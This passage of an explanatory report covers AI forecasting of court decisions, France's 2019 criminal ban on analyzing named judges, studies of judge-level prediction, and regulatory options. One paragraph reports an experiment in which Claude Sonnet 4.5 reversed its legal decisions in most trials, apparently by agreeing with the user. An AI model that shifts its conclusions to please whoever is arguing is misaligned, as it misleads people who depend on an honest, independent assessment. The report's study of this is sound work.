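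To test whether the simulators raised the right issues, the researchers had each one respond to a lawyer's opening statement three times as each of the nine justices, for a total of 27 questions. Five of the eight simulators touched on more than 60% of the legal issues raised in the real argument. When a question had to cover every part of an issue, the best simulator covered 41%. The test didn't measure how many of the 27 questions would have wasted the lawyer's time. The strongest simulators used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model that may have been trained on the 2024 transcripts.

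The simulated justices were also too polite. In tests where the lawyer breached courtroom decorum, even the best simulators objected less than 40% of the time. When the lawyer switched to arguing for the other side, they objected less than 10% of the time. A lawyer who rehearsed only with such a system could be badly prepared for a hostile bench.

Most of this is improvement rather than gaming, because a lawyer who finds and fixes a weakness in an argument has a better case. Rich clients already pay former judges to stage rehearsals. Zhang and colleagues hope that simulators will give other lawyers something similar, but they did not measure whether practicing with a simulator helps anyone win.

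### Judges who know their own statistics

Judges can react to forecasts too. A judge who learns that similar motions usually succeed might grant the next one because it feels safer. Chief Justice Roberts had this pressure in mind when he spoke of the courage needed to rule against an algorithm. Another judge might decide a few close cases against the forecast because they resent being predictable or want to lose a reputation for favoring plaintiffs.

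If judges departed from a model's predictions, the change would show up as errors, though slowly. When a judge who has granted 60 of 100 motions starts granting half of them, the overall grant rate is still 58% after 20 more rulings. Conformity to the predictions would be harder to notice because it makes the forecasts look more accurate. A vendor could report rising accuracy as proof of a better model when it rose because judges had moved toward the predictions.

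There is almost no evidence about which reaction is more common. The Waco judge responded to litigants' choices by attracting cases, which is different from changing a ruling to fit a statistic. Remarks by Roberts and Sotomayor show that justices have noticed the forecasts, but neither said that a forecast had changed a vote. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would show randomly chosen judges their own statistics and compare their later rulings with those of the other judges.

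### What an opponent can expose

Courts guard against one-sided persuasion by letting the other side answer, and an experiment by Suttle and Lillis suggests that this helps with models too. They first asked each model to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the opposite result. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 also saw its earlier answer, it reversed its decision in 55% to 66% of trials, apparently because it tended to agree with the user. With an advocate on each side, there is no single user to agree with, and Suttle and Lillis conclude that this largely neutralizes the problem.

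An opponent can point out that a quotation is misleading, that a citation doesn't support the claim, or that a complaint left out a warning letter. Engstrom and Gelbach make a similar argument about forum shopping. If both sides can afford good forecasts, a party that sees its opponent trying to move the case to a more favorable court has a strong reason to tell the judge.

This protection works best when the two sides are evenly matched. The strongest advocate won 63% to 90% of the time against an opponent that had also filed an argument, but a weaker one. Engstrom and Gelbach expect judges would need to step in mainly where one side has far more money. Some tactics also give an opponent no chance to reply. For example, a claimant can't contest a success rate that an insurer lowered by settling other people's claims, because the information needed to correct it is in the insurer's files.

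## Why did France ban judge analytics, and what else can regulators do?

Since March 2019, anyone who uses a French judge's name to analyze or predict that judge's decisions has risked up to five years in prison. Lawmakers wanted to stop litigants from shopping for judges and to protect judges from pressure. French companies can still sell predictions of court decisions if they leave out the identities of judges and court staff, although people often describe the law as a ban on predicting court decisions.

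### From open data to a ban

The ban grew out of a plan to make French courts more open. In October 2016, a law promised free online access to the decisions of the civil and criminal courts. That year Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine learning specialist, published a comparison of French judges in asylum cases. Verfassungsblog's *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), by the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen, reports that some judges turned down almost all applicants and others very few. Benesty also set up SupraLegem, a non-profit website where anyone could look up such differences. Judges did not comment when Benesty sent them the analysis in advance, but the website drew many emails from lower-court judges and several critical articles from the administrative judges' union.

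Langford and Madsen find the evidence of bias compelling because the sample was large and the courts assigned cases at random. Luck alone can't explain differences that big. If two judges with identical habits each decided 200 randomly assigned cases and rejected about half, their rejection rates would differ by more than ten percentage points only about one time in twenty. The comparison depends on random assignment, because a judge who received mostly hopeless applications would reject more of them without being any harsher.

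A government commission under the law professor Loïc Cadiet then studied how to publish court decisions. In *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, published under the name pommedeterresautee, Benesty reports that the commission saw the profiling and scoring of judges as the main danger, and that judges disagreed about where to draw the line. The commission proposed a mild remedy in January 2018, recommending transparency, light public supervision and certification for predictive tools, according to a ministerial answer in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament.

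Parliament went further. The Senate wanted courts to publish decisions in a way that prevented anyone from identifying the judges. In the lower house, Forteza and Belhamiti (2018), in *Amendement n° CL721*, objected that no European country hid its judges' names, and proposed publishing the names but forbidding their reuse. Their amendment lapsed, but the governing party, La République en Marche, then proposed a similar compromise with criminal penalties, in an Assemblée nationale amendment that became law almost unchanged. Judges' names stayed public, though some judges had asked for anonymity, and researchers could go to prison for using the names.

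### What Article 33 forbids

The ban is in Article 33 of the justice reform of March 23, 2019, published in France's official gazette (Journal officiel, 2019). The article adds the same rules to the code for the administrative courts, which hear disputes with the state, and to the code for the ordinary civil and criminal courts.

Courts must publish their decisions online for free, after removing the names of private individuals who are parties or third parties. The names of judges and court clerks normally stay. A court must also hide anything that identifies them if publishing it would threaten someone's safety or privacy.

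Article 33 prohibits anyone from reusing the identity data of "magistrats" or court registry staff with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analyzing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The term "magistrats" includes prosecutors as well as judges. The ban does not cover lawyers, expert witnesses or companies, so a firm may still publish statistics about them if it follows ordinary data protection law. The words "or effect" mean that a website's owner could break the law without intending to rank anyone. There is no exception for researchers, journalists or non-commercial users.

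Article 33 takes its penalties from three existing articles of the penal code. Article 226-18 punishes the unlawful collection of personal data with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to €300,000. Article 226-24 extends liability to companies, whose maximum fine is five times as high, and Article 226-31 adds penalties such as a ban on practicing one's profession. Lawmakers therefore borrowed the five-year maximum from a broad class of data offenses rather than setting it specifically for studying judges, and a court could impose much less.

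A lesser-known part of the article also limits research. Anyone can ask a court for copies of its decisions, but the court can refuse requests that are abusive because they are too numerous, repetitive or systematic. A researcher who needs 10,000 judgments from before the open data program may therefore have trouble getting them.

### What remains lawful

A company can still tell a client that workers with similar claims win 60% of the time in the Lyon appeals court, because the estimate doesn't use anyone's identity. It can also compare courts, regions and types of dispute, and forecast the amount of an award. Companies such as Predictice kept selling such estimates after 2019. In a small court where one judge hears every family case, the statistics for family cases describe that judge's record. Publishing them is probably lawful because the company hasn't used the judge's identity data,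 even though any local lawyer would know who the judge was.

Prosecutors don't appear to have charged anyone under the ban so far, but the threat of prison can still discourage research. Langford and Madsen wondered whether the police would arrest them for their research on French judges at international courts if they visited France.

Their article reads the ban very broadly. Legal scholars routinely connect a doctrine with the judge who developed it, and under a literal reading of the ban, even that counts as analyzing a named judge's practice. A commenter on the article added that a litigant seeking a biased judge's removal may have to analyze that judge's behavior.

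The Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which reviews new laws before they take effect, described the ban more narrowly. Its *Décision n° 2019-778 DC* (2019) upheld the ban but struck out a different part of Article 33. The Council reasoned that lawmakers wanted to stop people from processing personal data to build profiles of judges and court staff. Such profiles could lead to pressure on judges, or to strategic choices of court that would distort the working of justice. If the offense is profiling through data processing, a professor who criticizes one judge's reasoning in one case faces little risk of prosecution. But no criminal court seems to have confirmed this reading.

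The Council also found that the ban treated litigants equally and left the trial fair. This part is less convincing, because lawyers who appear in the same court every week know which judges are strict, and no law stops them from telling their clients. The ban mainly affects people who would need data to learn this, such as lawyers from another city.

The Council's reasoning also did not address freedom of expression, which is the basis of Langford and Madsen's main objection. They accept that protecting judges from unfounded attacks can be a legitimate aim under the European Convention on Human Rights, but argue that a ban covering all research, with a heavy maximum sentence, goes well beyond what is necessary.

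### How much does a judge's name reveal?

The ban makes forecasts less accurate only if judges' names help predict outcomes. *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) tested how much they help, using French appeals about where a child should live after the parents separate. French law gives judges a lot of freedom in these cases, so differences between judges should be easy to find. The data covered 18,937 rulings, one for each child, from 10,306 cases. A language model extracted facts from each decision, such as what each parent had asked for, what the child wanted and who lived near the school.

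Zambrano trained 13 models, each on the rulings of a single presiding judge, and one general model on 11,975 rulings by other judges. Each model predicted whether the child would live with the mother (67% of rulings), the father (22%) or both (10%). The best single-judge model had an average F1 score of 92.85% across the three outcomes, compared with 82.63% for the best version of the general model.

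The ten-point gap is misleading. The 92.85% is the best of 78 scores, since Zambrano tried three algorithms and two ways of balancing the training data for each of the 13 judges. It also comes from only 63 test rulings, of which seven ordered shared custody. That outcome counts for a third of the score, so one or two rulings can move it by several points. With the other way of balancing the data, the same judge's model scored 86.54%, lower than the general model's 88.59% on that judge's test rulings.

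A fairer test compares both kinds of model on the same judge's rulings. Zambrano reports the necessary scores for the second way of balancing the data, and averaging them over the 13 judges gives these results:

| Algorithm | Judges whose own model beat the general one | Average lead in F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 13 of 13 | 5 points |
| Boosted decision trees | 9 of 13 | 3 points |
| Support vector machine | 9 of 13 | 6 points |

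Part of this smaller lead might have appeared even if all 13 judges decided alike. Most cases involved more than one child, and judges usually send siblings to live with the same parent. The test sets were almost exactly a fifth of each judge's rulings, which suggests that Zambrano divided the data by child rather than by family. A judge's own model could then have been trained on one sibling and tested on another. The general model didn't have this advantage, because it was trained on other judges' cases.

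Some of the differences may also be between courts rather than judges, since most of the 13 judges sat in only one court. A few results also don't fit the idea that each judge rules in a distinctive way. For example, the random forest trained on the rulings of a judge in Caen and Lyon, whom Zambrano calls "Echevin", predicted the rulings of "Anatole" in Nancy better than the model trained on Anatole's own rulings did.

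The parents' requests mattered far more than the judge. When Zambrano removed those requests and the child's wishes from the data, the random forests' scores fell by 10 to 30 points.

Zambrano also describes an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights in which Medvedeva and two colleagues gave a model only the judges' surnames. It predicted 65% of outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the judge elected for the accused country normally sits on the case, so the surnames also identify that country. The Court rules against some countries much more often than others.

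Britain has no such ban, and its Employment Tribunal publishes judges' names. *Towards Explainable Adjudicative Variance* (Sójka, Steffek and Grabmair, 2026) used the names as one input to models of 13,937 tribunal decisions, which predicted whether a case ended in a win, a loss, a partial win or another outcome. Adding the judge's identity to the prompt of a fine-tuned language model raised its average F1 score from 57.2 to 60.1. The gain was only one point when the model had also been trained on a more detailed list of outcomes. In a smaller model, attaching the judge's identity to every case lowered the score. It raised the score, by about three points, only when the model could learn when to use it.

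Sójka and colleagues then took each test case, replaced the real judge with 32 others in turn, and measured how much the forecast changed. Their best model's forecasts changed considerably more than the prompted model's. This measures how much a model relies on the judge's identity, not how differently real judges would decide the same case. The facts also came from finished judgments, so a model given the judge's identity may be better at detecting how that judge describes the facts of a winning case.

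The evidence suggests that knowing the judge's name improves the average forecast by a few points at most. This agrees with Lera and colleagues' study of American lawsuits, in which judges' track records contributed little. But even when the average effect is small, a few judges can differ greatly from the rest. Zambrano describes a study by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta that compared three judges who granted asylum unusually often with three who seldom or never did. LGBTQIA+ applicants did 54% better before the generous judges, and minors did 20% better. The researchers chose the six judges for being extreme, so a gap was certain, but it still affected real applicants. The study also found that the strict judges received a disproportionate share of applicants from vulnerable groups.

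The French ban therefore costs forecasters little, but it makes it much harder for the public to discover judges like these.

### Can researchers work around the ban?

To stay within the law, Zambrano used software that separated the part of each decision naming the judges from the part giving the outcome. The software replaced the names with pseudonyms before linking the pseudonyms to the outcomes, so it never linked a real name to an outcome.

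It is uncertain whether this is enough. The study still used judges' names to sort rulings by judge, and its purpose was to analyze how those judges decide. Zambrano also gives each judge's court, years of service there and number of cases, which might let someone with access to the decisions identify "Anatole" despite the pseudonym. However, the Constitutional Council was worried about pressure on judges and strategic choices of court, and a study that names no one creates little risk of either.

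Sójka and colleagues, who mention the French ban, distinguish on ethical grounds between profiling judges to win cases and checking whether a legal system treats similar cases alike. They published no judge's name, and only researchers with ethical clearance can get the data. France could write the same distinction into law by banning the sale of judge profiles and letting approved researchers study differences between judges without publishing names. The public would then learn how much judges vary without litigants learning which judge to look for. But no outsider could hold an unusually harsh judge to account, though researchers could give the names to the president of the court in confidence.

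### What are judges afraid of?

French judges have reasons to worry about publicity. The *Note de l'Union syndicale des magistrats au groupe de travail* (2025), from USM, the largest union of judges and prosecutors, describes a judge who was picking up her son from school when another parent all but ordered her to justify an acquittal. Someone confronted another judge, who was on vacation, about rulings in immigration cases. Several women use their maiden names at work to protect their children.

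The ban on analytics doesn't protect these judges, because an angry parent needs only a name and one ruling. Removing names from the published decisions might not have helped the first judge either, because the press had named her. USM also points out that a judge can ask for their name to be hidden in a particular decision, but if the request is refused and then granted on appeal, search engines may already have indexed the page.

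USM's worry about independence has more to do with analytics. A judge who knows the public can see a league table might rule closer to the average to avoid criticism, whatever the law requires. Judges made the same argument against SupraLegem. Such a change would be bad if the judge had been unusual because they read the law more carefully than others, but good if they had been rejecting asylum seekers without reading their files.

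The union also objects that statistics can label a presiding judge as lenient or severe when a panel made the decision, and the panel's members change at almost every hearing. This criticism is sound because French judgments carry no dissents, so a judge whom the other two outvoted would get the blame for their decision. It is a reason to do the statistics properly, or to limit them to judges who sit alone, but it doesn't justify prison sentences. Courts can also address judge shopping more directly by assigning cases at random.

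### Should France hide the names?

In February 2025 the justice minister asked a working group under Daniel Ludet whether the 2019 compromise still made sense. The union USM told the group that generative AI had made it much easier to combine court decisions with social media and other data, and that France should hide the names of all judges and clerks, as Luxembourg does. The group delivered its report, *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (Ludet, 2025), in July, and USM (2025) welcomed it for adopting its proposal. In November, slides on the website of the Council of Europe (2025) still listed hiding the names among France's "ongoing thoughts".

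In 2026 the proposal reached parliament as Article 10 of a criminal justice bill, which would have removed the names of judges, prosecutors and clerks from all decisions released as open data. The lower house adopted two amendments from June that deleted the article. In *Amendement n° 26*, K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues (2026) defended open data as serving the general interest. In *Amendement n° 6*, Houlié (2026) argued that decisions without names would be harder to understand, put in context and analyze. The point about analysis is slightly odd because French law already makes it a crime to analyze a judge's practice by name, but names have other uses. For example, a journalist can check whether a judge had a personal connection to one of the parties.

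Hiding the names would also widen the gap between insurers and the people who make claims against them. The parties to a case receive the full judgment, including the judges' names. An insurer that has been through 5,000 lawsuits would therefore have 5,000 judgments with names, while the public would have none. Using them to profile judges would still be illegal, but people outside the company would be unlikely to notice.

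The minister also asked whether companies should pay for court data. USM thinks they should, because they profit from the work of judges and clerks. A large vendor could afford fees like those of the American federal courts more easily than a legal aid group that wants to build a free tool. If France charges for the data, it could exempt non-commercial users.

### Rules for the tools

The European Union's AI Act regulates tools according to their purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems that a judicial authority, or someone acting on its behalf, uses to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a particular case. The list also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy.

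Most products in this field fall outside that category. A law firm forecasting a ruling, an insurer deciding what to offer and a funder valuing a claim are not judicial authorities and don't act for one. The same software could become high-risk if a court bought it to help judges decide cases. This distinction makes some sense, because a judge's mistake binds people who had no say in the choice of tool. But it leaves out an insurer that uses a model to make a low offer to someone without a lawyer, and that offer may be the only decision the person ever gets. The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this category until December 2027 at the latest.

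The Council of Europe, a separate organization with 46 member states, adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018, while the French parliament was debating its ban. The charter isn't binding and has five principles: respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency and fairness, and user control. An appendix sorts uses of AI by how much caution they need, and lists judge profiling and the prediction of decisions as uses that need more scientific study first. A country that followed this advice would encourage the kind of research that Article 33 puts at risk.

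Courts can also write rules for themselves. In October 2026, France's highest civil and criminal court adopted an ethics charter for its use of AI that goes beyond what regulations require, according to the Cour de cassation's *IA : la Cour se dote d’une charte éthique* (2026). Such a charter can govern how judges use AI, but it does not bind litigants who try to predict judges' decisions.

The Cadiet commission's idea of certification would fit commercial forecasters better than any of these rules. A certifier could require a vendor to publish its accuracy on later cases, the base rate for the same cases and the calibration of its probabilities. Buyers of Pre/Dicta or Blue J could then tell whether the advertised figures were meaningful. Vendors could comply at little expense, since they need these numbers to improve their models.

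### What courts can keep to themselves

Courts can also influence forecasts by deciding what to reveal and when. Stiglitz thinks the legal system needs some predictability but not too much, and proposes that courts adjust how much information they release, as an alternative to regulating the software.

The least restrictive option is to change when a court announces which judges will hear a case. US federal appeals courts usually decide cases in panels of three, and they already differ in when they name the panel. The D.C. Circuit does so about two months before oral argument, the Eighth Circuit about one month before, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits only on the morning of the argument. The D.C. Circuit chose early disclosure partly because it hoped some parties would settle to avoid certain panels, which would reduce its workload.

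Suppose a party with a $100,000 claim would win 70% of the time before half of a court's panels and 30% of the time before the other half. Until the court names the panel, the best forecast is 50%, and the parties will bargain around $50,000. Once they know the panel, they will bargain around $70,000 or $30,000. Disclosing the panel late therefore makes settlements fairer between similar litigants. It also keeps parties from selectively settling the cases that drew an unfavorable panel, which would skew the precedents the court sets. However, it gives lawyers less time to prepare for their judges. Late disclosure can't work for the US Supreme Court, where everyone knows who will sit.

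Courts could also stop signing their opinions, which would give models less data about each judge. Stiglitz notes that this requires a bigger change in judicial culture and might change the decisions as well as the forecasts. Suppressing dissents would remove even more, because individual judges' votes are probably the most useful data for modeling a court. The EU's Court of Justice and France's highest administrative court publish no dissents, and Germany's constitutional court published none until 1971. Suppressing dissents would be a drastic step for American courts, and the public would lose the dissenting judges' arguments.

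France's experience suggests that these measures have limits. French courts already issue a single judgment on behalf of the whole court, but Benesty could still compare judges because the decisions named them.

Withholding information also affects the two sides unequally, because repeat players learn the judges' habits anyway. Stiglitz also mentions the opposite measure, making court records free and machine-readable so that parties can train models more easily. That would make courts more predictable, but it would do more for people who have no files of their own.

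### Sharing the forecasts

Procedural rules could address the imbalance between the parties. A court could prevent selective disclosure by requiring any party that shows a forecast to an opponent or a mediator to hand over every forecast it obtained for the case, along with the facts it entered. In the earlier example of the plaintiff with five forecasts, the defendant would see all five, and both sides could use their average, which would typically be off by about 4.5 percentage points, compared with ten for a single forecast.

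A stricter rule could require parties to share all their forecasts, even those they show to no one. That would discourage people from paying for forecasts, since their opponents would get them for free. It could also expose a lawyer's strategy, which the facts entered to produce a forecast can reveal. In the US, the rule would also conflict with the work-product doctrine. Requiring parties to share only the forecasts they choose to cite would avoid most of these problems, though an insurer could escape the rule by making a low offer without mentioning the forecast behind it.

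To affect that insurer, a court would have to order it to share data on past settlements, with names removed. Claimants could then see how much other people had received for similar injuries. Insurers would object that the data is valuable and confidential, and people who settled on the promise of secrecy might object too. A regulator could address some of these objections by collecting the figures from all insurers and publishing only settlement ranges for each type of injury.

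The simplest way to give both sides the same forecast is for the court to provide it, as Mexico City's labor court did with researchers' help. Such a forecast doesn't need judges' names, so even French law would allow it. France's justice ministry began developing a similar tool in 2020. The algorithm, DataJust, was meant to learn from appeals decisions what courts award for personal injuries, partly to give victims and insurers a common reference. The ministry abandoned it in January 2022.

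Someone other than the judge should prepare a court's forecast, and the judge shouldn't see it. Because the court gains from every settlement, a rule should also require the court to give both parties the same sheet, listing all the possible outcomes and the forecasting tool's past errors.
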